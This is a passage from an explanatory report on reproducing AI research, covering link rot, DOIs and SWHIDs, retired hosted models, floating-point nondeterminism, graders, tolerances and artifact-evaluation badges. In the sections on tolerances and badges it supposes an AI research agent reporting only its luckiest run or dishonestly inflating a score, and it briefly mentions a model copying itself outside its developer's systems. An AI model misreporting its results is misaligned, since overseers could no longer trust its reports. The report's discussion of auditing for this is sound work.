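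The average of 6%, 22% and 76% is about 35%, but it isn't meaningful because the 6% is a share of code addresses, the 22% of whole repositories and the 76% of pages that still load. A single repository closure can break thousands of links, while a changed page may differ by one word. The 95% from Calano and colleagues is the share of files that would have no copy in that archive if GitHub closed. Most of those files are still on GitHub, so the figure doesn't measure loss. The links also differ in age, and every study that compared old and new links found more failures among the old ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in Federer's three-year range.

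Most of the studies also depend on programs that extract links from papers, and these programs miss some. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust URL Extraction for Open Science*, found 87 links by hand in ten papers. A simple search of text extracted from the PDFs found only 22 of them, often missing a link because a line break had split it. Ten papers are too few for a reliable error rate, and the larger studies used more elaborate methods. Nobody knows whether the missed links fail more often than the others.

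A rate is more useful when it matches the object and the type of failure. For train.py on GitHub, the closest figure is the 5.2% for GitHub links, while the programming exercises are more like the data that Briney and Federer tested. None of the studies measured how often trained model weights disappear.

### How a DOI and a SWHID work

A DOI depends on a record that somebody maintains. The paper by Jones and colleagues has the DOI 10.1371/journal.pone.0167475. The part before the slash belongs to the publisher, PLOS. PLOS chose the rest and registered the full DOI with the paper's web address. When a reader follows the DOI, a central service looks up the registered address and sends the browser there. If PLOS moves the paper, it can register the new address and the DOI stays the same.

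A DOI isn't derived from the content of the file it identifies, so if the custodian replaces a dataset with a corrected version under the same DOI, a reader can't detect the change from the identifier. The DOI also stops working if the custodian moves the file without updating the record, or closes without transferring its collection to someone else. Jones and colleagues note that academic publishers have a strong incentive to keep their links working, because they want people to use their collections. A short-lived research project may have no such incentive.

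A SWHID, or SoftWare Hash IDentifier, comes from the content itself. Software Heritage developed the system, and it became an international standard in 2025 with ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025). The encyclopedia article *SoftWare Hash IDentifier* includes this example:

`swh:1:cnt:4d99d2d18326621ccdd70f5ea66c2e2ac236ad8b`

The first two parts name the system and its version, and "cnt" means that the identifier refers to the contents of one file. The last part is a hash of those contents. Anyone who has the file can calculate the identifier without registering it. This file came from a project on Gitorious, which has since closed, but people can still use the identifier to check whether a surviving copy is genuine.

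Folders and commits have SWHIDs too. A folder's hash covers the names and hashes of everything inside it, and a commit's hash covers the top folder and the earlier history. If one character in train.py changes, the file, its folder and any commit that includes the change all get new identifiers. So a single identifier in the paper can specify the exact version of the whole project.

Like any hash, a SWHID is little use if nobody has kept a copy of the file, and ISO explicitly leaves finding a copy outside the standard. The hash also stops matching if only the invisible characters that mark the ends of lines change, even though the code will usually behave the same. SWHIDs use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have created two different files with the same hash. A forger would have to prepare both files in advance, so the risk is remote unless the depositor is the person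 under audit. A separate list of SHA-256 hashes guards against this forgery.

A DOI helps a reader find the deposit, and a SWHID then lets the reader check whether the code inside is the code the paper describes.

### Deletion, takedowns and licences

Owners delete projects for ordinary reasons, such as tidying an account or leaving an employer. But a developer whose safety result turns out to be wrong also has a motive to remove the evidence, so at least one copy should be somewhere the developer can't delete it. A copy in Software Heritage survives when the owner deletes the GitHub project. Data repositories commonly restrict the deletion of published records, and good practice after a withdrawal is to leave a "tombstone" page at the DOI that describes what was there and why it was removed.

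Other people can also force a removal. In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a copyright complaint from the American recording industry, and restored it about three weeks later. Archives receive legal demands too, and may have to comply. AI agents add to the risk because they can copy web data into a project without checking for personal information or copyrighted text. If the Gemma team puts the exercises and train.py in the same deposit, a complaint about one exercise could make the code unavailable, so separate deposits are safer.

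Licences can prevent a deposit. Open-source licences let anyone copy and republish code, but code without a licence generally remains under its author's full copyright, even on a public page. A dataset's terms may forbid redistribution. Model weights have their own terms. Google's terms for Gemma 3 let people share modified versions if they pass on the same restrictions on use, so the team could publish its trained model.

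If a licence forbids publishing a file, the team can still publish its hash, source and download date, and keep a private copy if the terms allow. It is better for an independent institution to hold the restricted copy, because auditors then don't have to rely on the team's cooperation.

For the Gemma run, a sensible division would be:

| Material | Where to deposit it | What to put in the paper |
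|---|---|---|
| Code, lock file and logs | A public code host, followed by an immediate request to Software Heritage | The SWHID of the commit |
| Training exercises, saved answers and trace | A data repository, with restricted access if necessary | The DOI and SHA-256 hashes |
| Trained weights and container image | A data repository that accepts large files, with a second copy at another institution | The DOI and SHA-256 hashes |
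| Web pages that the agent used | A web archive, during the run | The original address, the archived address and the date |

Klein and Van de Sompel recommend giving all three details for a web page because web archives can also move or close. With the original address and the date, a reader can look for a copy from the same period in another archive.

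## Handling hosted models and hardware that cannot be archived

The Gemma team can deposit its code, data and trained weights, but it cannot archive three other things the study used: Claude Opus 4.5, which acted as the researcher; GPT-5-mini, which grades the benchmark's creative writing and health answers; and the H100, a chip that a cloud company will eventually replace.

Losing a hosted model matters most when the study is about that model. If a paper reports how often Opus 4.5 breaks the rules of a task, researchers can't confirm the number by testing a different model.

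### Retirement dates

Both hosted models are due to shut down within weeks. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google's changelog shows that Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one instead.

| Developer | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Example |
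|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version from September 2025, ended on November 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | They fail | GPT-5 and o3 end on December 11, 2026 |
| Google | Varies: 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, over three months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | For several models, a newer model answers | Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash since October 8, 2026 |

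OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice. In October 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the schedule doesn't list a reason for these retirements.

A request to a retired Anthropic or OpenAI model returns an error, like a dead link. Google's rerouting to a newer model is closer to content drift, because the request succeeds and an auditor who hasn't read the changelog could mistake the newer model's answers for the old one's. This can happen soon after a study. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks before it began the rerouting. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists the same rerouting for Gemini 2.5 Pro from December 1, 2026.

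Auditors can also lose access to a hosted model before authors do. On its cloud platform, Google blocks new users one month before a model retires. In September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, which would have shut out most independent auditors.

Providers also remove settings and stored files. Anthropic's newest interface rejects any request that sets a temperature, and Google has deprecated the setting. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI planned to close its services for storing reusable prompts and for running graders. When it shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models customers fine-tuned from it. A team that kept its grading instructions only in such a service could lose them while the grader is still available.

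### What a promise to keep the weights is worth

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's retirement page includes no such promise, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

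Because the commitment preserves the weights, Anthropic could run Opus 4.5 again if a regulator in 2030 doubted the result of an old experiment. But an outside auditor has no right to a rerun. Anthropic decides whether to bring a model back, even if the result under audit is its own. The auditor would also have to trust that the revived model was the original, and that it ran with the same software and instructions, which the weights don't include.

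Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. So far it has kept only one retired model available to outside users. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026, and developers can request access. Anthropic intends to approve requests liberally but has not promised to keep other models available in this way.

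Keeping weights forever could also be unwise. *On model weight preservation* considers a model with capabilities so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down in an emergency. If somebody could steal the stored weights, or the model could copy itself outside the developer's systems, the developer might have to destroy them. Researchers could then be unable to run the models they have the most reason to investigate later.

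### Studies that nobody can rerun

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most common language models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had a retirement date less than two years after publication. In 256 mentions (2.9%), the model was retired before the paper was published.

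The 41.6% figure is already out of date. OpenAI has since set a retirement date for GPT-4o and its smaller version, which had none when Wolfrath and colleagues collected their data. The share could now be as high as 58%, depending on when the papers that used these models appeared. Both figures measure lost access, since nobody tried to rerun the studies.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 18 studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete artifacts. Only five could be run, and none of those reproduced all the original results. Withdrawn models affected five of the 18 studies, while missing files and problems with package versions affected six each. An auditor can sometimes rewrite a missing script or find an old package, but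 cannot rebuild a withdrawn model.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared how consistently eight hosted models identified the structure of a prompt. Sarkar finished the measurements on June 11, 2026, and the hosting company withdrew four of the models on July 15. All eight belonged to families with open weights, so an auditor may still be able to download some of them, but would have to run them on different software and hardware from the service Sarkar tested.

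### A changed model under the same name

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same, which is hard to detect because its answers vary even when it hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and some services reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and recorded these values for the first token of each reply. They then looked for unusually large jumps between the average values of consecutive days.

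Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which many companies host. None involved the 19 models on OpenAI's own service, where the average rate would predict about six. This fits OpenAI's promise to keep dated versions stable. The method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only with services that reveal the probabilities, which were 23% of those the team could reach through one large gateway.

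Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a team could record these values throughout a study. An auditor who repeats the request while the model is still available can then check whether it has changed. For services that return only text, *You've Changed (2025)* describes how to compare writing samples statistically and suggests that developers share the work through public observatories.

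### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can vary because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next BF16 number after 1 is 1.0078125, so anything in between is rounded to one or the other.

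| Order of addition | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | About 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 |

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the software may split the sums differently for a batch of eight than for a batch of 32. *The Token Not Taken (2026)*, summarising work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a user's answer can depend on what other requests arrive at the same time, even when the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch.

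A tiny difference can change a model's output when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word, and everything it wrote afterwards built on it.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a mathematics test with only 30 problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a test with 500 problems, the figures were 1.04 and 0.12 points. Over 90% of the problems there produced at least two differently worded answers in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of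 these differences therefore did not change whether the answer was right.

A provider could prevent much of the variation in a hosted model's outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that specially written GPU code has produced identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches. An auditor can use such code with open weights but can't install it on the provider's server.

### Newer chips and repeated training

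Someone auditing an old experiment may have only newer GPUs, which can split and order the same sums differently. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on the later L40S, and more with four GPUs than with two. They did not report how much changing only the GPU shifts a benchmark score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores shifted by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so the combined effect of hardware and software can be large.

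*Beyond Reproducibility (2026)* points out that variation in output on a single GPU comes from batch size. An auditor with open weights can remove most of the variation by using one GPU and a fixed batch size, or by calculating in FP32, which roughly doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, using 34% less memory than full FP32. These methods give the auditor a stable score, but not necessarily the original one. For example, if evaluate.py first ran in BF16, an FP32 run might give 36% every time even though the original score was different.

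Training magnifies the problem because each step starts from the rounded weights of the step before. Some GPU code also lets parallel calculations finish in any order, so two runs with the same seed on the same chip can produce different weights. Libraries offer settings meant to prevent this, but Yuan and colleagues report that these settings don't always work. None of these measurements show how much retraining would change Gemma's score, which is another reason to keep the trained weights.

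A faster GPU could also have changed the Gemma run more obviously. The training run that timed out at 38% might have finished, and the agent would then have had no reason to try the smaller one. When an experiment has a time limit, hardware speed should be recorded because it is part of the experiment's design.

### Saved answers and second graders

Saving every output is the easiest substitute for archiving a hosted model. Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs and could still recalculate most of the results after the models became unavailable. The recalculation exposed several mistakes in the original analysis and required no new requests to a model. Similarly, an auditor with the saved answers and grades from GPT-5-mini could recount the scores and judge whether the grades were reasonable. The auditor could not use the files to find out how the model would respond to a new prompt, or to prove that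 GPT-5-mini wrote the grades.

The auditor could also have another model grade the saved answers. This works best if the team already did so while the first grader was available. Suppose an open-weight model grades the same health answers before December 11 and agrees with GPT-5-mini on 90% of them. An auditor in 2030 can rerun the open-weight model, confirm that it still gives the same grades, and expect it to disagree with GPT-5-mini on 10% of the answers. Without the earlier comparison, the auditor could not tell whether a disagreement came from an altered grade or from a difference between the graders. But agreement doesn't make the grades right, since both models might, for example, give longer answers higher grades.

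A new study can avoid the problem by using an open-weight grader from the start. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that has to stay reproducible, with the weights stored in a permanent archive. The team has to download the weights and run them itself, because hosted versions of open models changed most often in the study by Chauvin and colleagues. The main drawback is that the best hosted models may grade difficult work better.

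Replacing the model that produced the answers is riskier. Among the studies Angermeir and colleagues examined, one tested a way to improve prompts for summarising code. Most of that study relied on a withdrawn model, so they reran a smaller part with a version of GPT-3.5 that was possibly newer than the original. The method still beat its baseline for Java but lost to it for Python and PHP. The improved prompts may have helped the older model, so this result doesn't refute the original study.

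### Stating a tolerance

An exact match is often impossible, so authors should say in advance how close a rerun has to be. If a model samples its answers independently, the standard deviation of its score *p* on *n* problems is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the Gemma score, with *p* = 0.373 and *n* = 150, that limit is about 3.9 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points, so a rerun at 33% would be unremarkable, while one at 15% would need an explanation. This covers only random sampling of answers from the same trained model. A new training run or another GPU could add more variation.

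It is better to measure the variation by repeating the experiment. Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times and checked whether the published value fell within the range covering 95% of their results. One study reported a 79.9% success rate in translating Python code, but their range was 45.6% to 55.3%. The study did not record its exact version of GPT-4, so a different version may explain the gap.

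A wide range makes the test too easy to pass. In another study, a program for finding security flaws had a published precision of 75.2%, and reruns ranged from 53.1% to 81.5%. The published figure counts as reproduced, but so would 55%. An agent that dishonestly inflated Gemma's score from 35% to 37.3% would also probably escape notice. With any reasonable tolerance, reruns could still support the claim that training raised Gemma's score from zero to about a third of the problems, but not a claim that one training method beat another by two points.

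The wording of a tolerance also matters, because it can be relative or absolute. In Sarkar's software, the tolerance was described as relative to the average but applied as an absolute number. On the same data, the two readings gave 80 and 50 stable results out of 98. For Gemma, "within 5%" could mean 35.4% to 39.2% if relative, or 32.3% to 42.3% if absolute.

### Access through a third party

None of these substitutes lets an auditor run a new prompt on a withdrawn model. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research*, call for retirement methods that respect developers' interest in restricting access but still allow research. Sarkar recounts that the two could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. A year later, *AI model history is being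 lost* (2025) described their paper as the only notable discussion of the problem its author had found.

An independent institution could hold the weights in trust, along with the software that served them, and run approved tests without releasing the model. Auditors would no longer need permission from the company under audit, and the weights could outlast the company. The institution would have to pay for suitable hardware and protect the weights as well as the developer does, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. It might be more practical for the developer to keep the weights while an outside body decides which access requests the developer must accept. Anthropic offers access to Opus 3 on request, which is a small step in that direction, but Anthropic still decides which requests to accept.

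## Checking the artifact at publication

Many computing conferences check artifacts around the time of publication, when they are easiest to run. This practice, called artifact evaluation, began in 2011 at FSE, a software engineering conference.

### How an evaluation works

EuroSys, a European conference on computer systems, has evaluated artifacts since 2021. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from its authors' experience of chairing it. Participation is optional for accepted papers. The evaluation has to fit between the paper's acceptance and the publisher's deadline for the final version.

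| Step | What happens | Time in the autumn round for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Authors hand in the artifact with an appendix, which lists the hardware and software it needs, the main claims it supports and how to reproduce them | 13 days after acceptance |
| "Kick the tires" | Evaluators check that they can open the artifact and have the right equipment | The next 7 days |
| Full evaluation | Evaluators run the artifact, write reviews and discuss problems anonymously with the authors, who can fix bugs and add instructions | The next 13 days |
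| Decision and deposit | Evaluators agree on the badges, and authors deposit the final artifact under a DOI | The last 4 days |

Between 2021 and the autumn 2025 round, the time evaluators had from submission to decision fell from 60 days to 20, although the number of artifacts rose from 22 to 45 a year.

Most evaluators are graduate students and early-career researchers who volunteer, and about three review each artifact. According to the chairs' report on sysartifacts (2022), a website for artifact evaluation in systems research, 65 evaluators wrote 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments that year for 33 artifacts. By 2025 the committee had more than 90 members. The sysartifacts guide for chairs recommends at most two full evaluations per person, because more usually leads to poor reviews or overwork. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 AI-produced artifacts three times each would take 1,500 evaluators.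 *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) calls the present system unsustainable even for the growing number of ordinary submissions, and proposes giving some of the work to agents.

Evaluators can use their own computers, academic clouds or, if an artifact needs unusual hardware, the authors' machines. Working on the authors' machines makes the check less independent, and a later auditor may not have access to them. D'Elia and colleagues expect this problem to grow with AI research, which often needs expensive graphics processors.

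The files can also change between the evaluation and the deposit. D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally remove important scripts or data while tidying up, and only thorough reviewers noticed. A similar website for security research, secartifacts, asks authors for a fixed reference to the version under evaluation and later for another to the final version, which together let an auditor see what changed.

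### What each badge certifies

An artifact that passes earns one or more badges, which appear on the paper's first page. Most conferences use some of ACM's five badges. The table draws on the definitions in sysartifacts' *Badges* and on the website of the programming conference OOPSLA (2024).

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a permanent public archive | Whether anything in it works |
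| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Evaluators found it documented, consistent, complete and able to run | Whether it produced the numbers in the paper |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | It is functional, and also easy for others to build on | Whether it produced the numbers in the paper |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly by using the authors' artifact | Which experiments they ran and how close they came |
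| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifact | Whether the authors' artifact works |

In practice, the requirements are looser than they sound. A functional artifact is supposed to be complete, but D'Elia and colleagues report that EuroSys and many other conferences accept a minimal working example. Evaluators usually award "Results Reproduced" after running only some of the paper's experiments, and sysartifacts' *Available Badges* allows the results to differ within a tolerance. In 2022, some EuroSys evaluators complained that the "Results Reproduced" badge was too "binary" because readers might think that every claim had been confirmed.

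*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out a more basic gap in the Functional and Reusable badges. They show that the code can produce results, but an author could submit working code and report numbers from a different, more favourable run. If the Gemma agent had reported only its luckiest run, evaluators who scored the submitted weights would still get about 37.3% and might award every badge the team asked for.

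In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) inspected 640 papers on using language models for programming tasks, along with the papers' files, but did not run the code. They conclude that badges often show that an artifact exists without guaranteeing that it runs correctly or will last.

The absence of a badge is even harder to interpret. Of the 293 papers EuroSys accepted between 2021 and 2025, 161 (55%) earned the Available badge, 136 (46%) the Functional badge and 75 (26%) the Reproduced badge. But in every year except 2023, about three quarters of the papers that applied for the Reproduced badge received it, so most papers without that badge had never applied for it. In 2023 fewer papers applied, and only 40% of them succeeded. D'Elia and colleagues attribute that year's low numbers to very long experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging.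 Authors who had not submitted an artifact told the 2022 chairs that they lacked time or had material they were not allowed to share.

According to D'Elia and colleagues, machine-learning conferences had no artifact evaluation as of 2025, so much AI research was not considered for badges. The field does run a separate reproducibility challenge.

### Whether evaluated artifacts last

For *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (2022), Winter, Timperley and colleagues collected 3,650 papers published between 2011 and 2020 at 12 conferences on software engineering and programming languages. They searched for links to artifacts and tested whether the links still worked.

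| Badges on the paper | Papers with a link to an artifact | Share with a working link |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated and Available | 676 | 99.9% |
| Available only | 67 | 97.0% |
| Evaluated only | 473 | 91.1% |
| Neither | 1,148 | 89.9% |

Evaluation alone made almost no difference to whether a link survived. Links in papers with the Available badge survived much more often, probably because the badge requires a host that keeps files for a long time. In the same study, 23% of links to institutional websites had broken, compared with 4% of links to public code hosts and 1% of DOIs and similar permanent identifiers. Part of the badge's advantage may come from the papers being newer, since ACM introduced the badge only in 2017.

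The EuroSys artifacts also lasted well. When D'Elia and colleagues checked them in March 2025, only two of the artifacts with an Available badge had disappeared. One had been on GitHub and the other on Zenodo, which removed it at the uploader's request and left a tombstone page. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors should need the conference's approval to delete an artifact with a badge, and that a paper should lose its badges if they delete the artifact without it.

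Winter and colleagues compared 1,920 GitHub projects and found that those with evaluated artifacts changed more often after publication, were maintained for longer and had been idle for less time. The differences were small. The share of projects reaching any given level of activity differed by at most 11 percentage points between the two groups. Maintenance can cause content drift. According to *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, at least half of artifacts need updates after the conference.

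It is unclear whether evaluated artifacts are reused more than unevaluated ones. Papers by other authors linked to 48 evaluated artifacts and 40 unevaluated ones, which slightly favours evaluation. But 138 papers linked to the unevaluated artifacts and only 61 to the evaluated ones. The study counted only links from papers in its own collection, so it missed most of any reuse that took place.

None of these comparisons can show that evaluation improved the artifacts, because authors who volunteer for it may be more careful anyway. Comparing the same conferences before and after they introduced evaluation is more informative. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a study of this kind, which found no statistically significant improvement in how many artifacts were available or worked.

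### Running 100 artifacts from ICSE

A working link doesn't show that the code behind it runs. To test whether it does, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, began with all 1,372 research papers from the 2015 to 2024 editions of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Of these, 1,085 linked to an artifact, 941 of the artifacts were still available, and 796 contained something to run. The researchers picked 100 of the 796 at random, with each year represented in proportion to its share.

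Muttakin, who had over 12 years of experience in software development, spent about 500 hours on the 100 artifacts. He set up a clean environment for each and followed the authors' instructions. If the instructions didn't name software versions, he used versions from two years before publication, since the experiments had probably started around then. He fixed errors where he could, but gave up on a problem after four hours if the documentation was too poor to help. Mondal then spent another 150 hours on the 37 artifacts that Muttakin had failed to run, and got one of them partly working.

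| Outcome | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Ran completely, and the results matched the paper | 14 |
| Ran completely, but at least some results differed | 12 |
| Ran completely, but nobody could tell whether the results matched | 12 |
| Ran completely, but produced no output | 2 |
| Ran partly | 24 |
| Did not run | 36 |

Forty artifacts ran completely, and 14 of them (35%) reproduced the original results. Only 13 of the 40 ran without changes, and 11 took more than eight hours. Some obstacles were tiny. One artifact stopped with a "division by zero" error, and it took five hours to discover that the instructions had left out a setting that gives a container access to the graphics processor.

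The classifications seem reliable. Four outside evaluators rechecked 20 of the artifacts and left every final classification unchanged. They disagreed at first about one because an evaluator's computer already had a package that the clean environment lacked. Authors can easily make the same mistake when they test artifacts on their own computers.

The sample included artifacts with and without badges, so 40% is not the success rate of evaluated artifacts. But a badge did not guarantee that an artifact would work. Muttakin and colleagues describe an ICSE 2023 artifact with both the Available and Reusable badges, but a user who tried it reported serious errors in 2024.

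### How much documentation helps

Muttakin and colleagues looked for five components in each artifact's documentation: an overview of the project, the hardware and operating system it needs, installation instructions, the commands to run, and a way to check the results. Of the artifacts with all five, 85.7% ran and 83.3% reproduced the results. For artifacts with only two, the figures were 37.5% and 55.6%. Every artifact with none of the five failed to run.

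These differences are large, but the group with complete documentation must have been small. If the 83.3% refers to the artifacts that ran, the two percentages fit a group of 7 or 14. Authors who write good instructions probably also write better code, so adding instructions to a poor artifact may help less than the figures suggest.

Details about the software environment had a similarly strong association with success. Of the artifacts that specified their system requirements, dependencies and versions, 78.8% ran completely, compared with 8% of those that specified none of the three. About two thirds of artifacts with a container or virtual machine ran, compared with 31% of those with source code alone. However, an image that works today may be hard to rebuild later. More than half of the containers that failed could not be repaired because the researchers could not access their contents,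 so Muttakin and colleagues recommend supplying the source code as well.

A complete list of packages can also cause trouble. One artifact listed more than 100 packages, including some that existed only on the author's computer, and installation failed until the researchers replaced those. A lock file that an agent makes on a cluttered machine could have the same fault. Installing from the list on a clean machine before publication would reveal the fault.

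Twelve artifacts ran, but nobody could check their results because they didn't explain which output corresponded to which number in the paper. For the Gemma run, the instructions could prevent this with one line saying that the scoring program should report 56 correct answers out of 150.

### Decayed, or never worked

An artifact that fails today may have worked at publication and decayed since, or it may never have worked on any computer except the author's. Better storage and preservation help prevent decay, but they don't fix defects the artifact had at publication.

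Older ICSE links fail much more often, as decay would predict, but older artifacts don't consistently run worse than newer ones.

| Year of the paper | Artifact links | Still available | Artifacts tested | Ran completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47 | 17 (36%) | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 51 | 19 (37%) | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 121 | 111 (92%) | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| 2023 | 197 | 187 (95%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 2024 | 213 | 200 (94%) | 22 | 7 (32%) |

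The 2024 artifacts did worse than those from 2021 and 2023, but they should have done best if decay caused most of the failures. With so few artifacts per year, though, the differences could be chance.

Even the fall in available links is only partly due to age. Availability is 37% for papers from 2016 and 77% for those from 2017, too large a difference for one extra year of decay to explain. Authors were changing how they shared artifacts at about that time. ACM introduced the Available badge in 2017, and Winter and colleagues found that links to institutional websites became less common from that year on. Zenodo's share of artifacts at four leading software engineering conferences rose from zero to 16% between 2017 and 2022, according to *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*.

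The share of ICSE papers that linked to an artifact also rose, from 56% in 2015 to 91% in 2024. Authors who shared artifacts when it was less common may have been unusually keen, while the recent figures include people who share because reviewers expect it. The sample also leaves out old artifacts whose links no longer worked, because the researchers could not test them.

Suppose that 80% of the artifacts from 2015 worked at first and half of those have since broken, while only 40% of the artifacts from 2024 ever worked and none of those have broken. A test today would find that 40% of the artifacts from each year work, which would wrongly suggest that age makes no difference. Comparing old papers with new ones mixes the effects of age with those of changing habits, and a larger sample would not separate them.

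Failures soon after publication are better evidence of original defects than later failures. In *Works on my QPU*, Köster, Franz and colleagues (2026) examined 127 quantum computing papers published since 2021. They report that only 31 provided code, and that 20 of these (64.5%) failed to run in a clean environment. Many projects failed shortly after publication, so the researchers suspect that some had never worked outside the original set-up. Several causes support this, such as missing files and paths to folders on the author's own computer.

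The 64.5% is probably too high an estimate of how often code fails when someone runs it. Köster and colleagues planned to run only artifacts that came with both documentation and a description of the software environment, and 11 of the 31 had no such description. If they kept to the plan, at least 11 of the 20 failures were artifacts they never ran. They don't report how many failures had each cause or how soon after publication each artifact failed.

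Unpinned packages are a defect from the start, but an evaluation at publication could easily miss them because the artifact still runs, so they don't fit neatly into either category.

### Testing the same artifacts again

Testing the same artifacts twice separates decay from original defects. Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement*, did this for seven open-source search engines from a 2015 reproducibility challenge. Each came with one script meant to index a large collection of web pages, run a set of searches and calculate a score. The challenge had published the scores the software originally produced. Four years later, Lin and Zhang ran the scripts on a server bought in 2017 and on another bought in 2019, which had a newer operating system, compiler and version of Java.

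| Search engine | 2017 server | 2019 server | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | Worked | Worked | None |
| ATIRE | Worked | Failed | The newer compiler rejected its code |
| JASS | Worked | Failed | It depends on ATIRE |
| Lucene | Worked | Failed | It used an undocumented feature that no longer works in newer versions of Java |
| Indri | Worked | Failed | It crashed when it began indexing |
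| Galago | Failed | Failed | It stopped with an error after indexing |
| MG4J | Failed | Failed | A file was no longer at its download address |

Five of the seven search systems worked on the older server, and only one worked on the newer server. Terrier and ATIRE reproduced the published scores exactly, and the scores from JASS and Lucene were within 0.0001 of the published ones. Indri's scores changed more, in one case from 0.2597 to 0.2746.

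Four engines ran on the older server but failed on the newer one in the same study, so their files were intact and the newer platform must have caused the failures. MG4J failed because of link rot. Galago's failure is harder to classify because it failed on both servers and may have been fragile from the beginning. Even Terrier had a defect from the start, since its script left out two of the experiments in the 2015 paper, which a careful evaluator could have noticed at the time.

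Seven search engines are too few to estimate a general rate of decay, but they show how misleading a single later test can be. Someone with only the 2019 server would have seen six of the seven fail and might have concluded that most of the artifacts were badly made. Lin and Zhang got ATIRE and Lucene running on that server after some debugging, but still counted both as failures because the scripts were supposed to work unaided.

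### Reading a badge five years later

If a paper about the Gemma run appears in 2027 with a Results Reproduced badge, an auditor in 2032 can't assume that its artifact still runs. None of these studies reran a large set of artifacts with badges after several years, so we don't know what share would still run.

The badge is still useful because it records that the scoring program worked at a known time. If the program fails in 2032, the auditor can start by looking for something that changed after 2027, such as a package, a graphics driver or a withdrawn model. Without the badge, the auditor would also have to consider that the program had never worked for anyone but its authors. The badge is weaker evidence if the evaluators used the authors' machine, since the artifact may depend on something found only on that machine.

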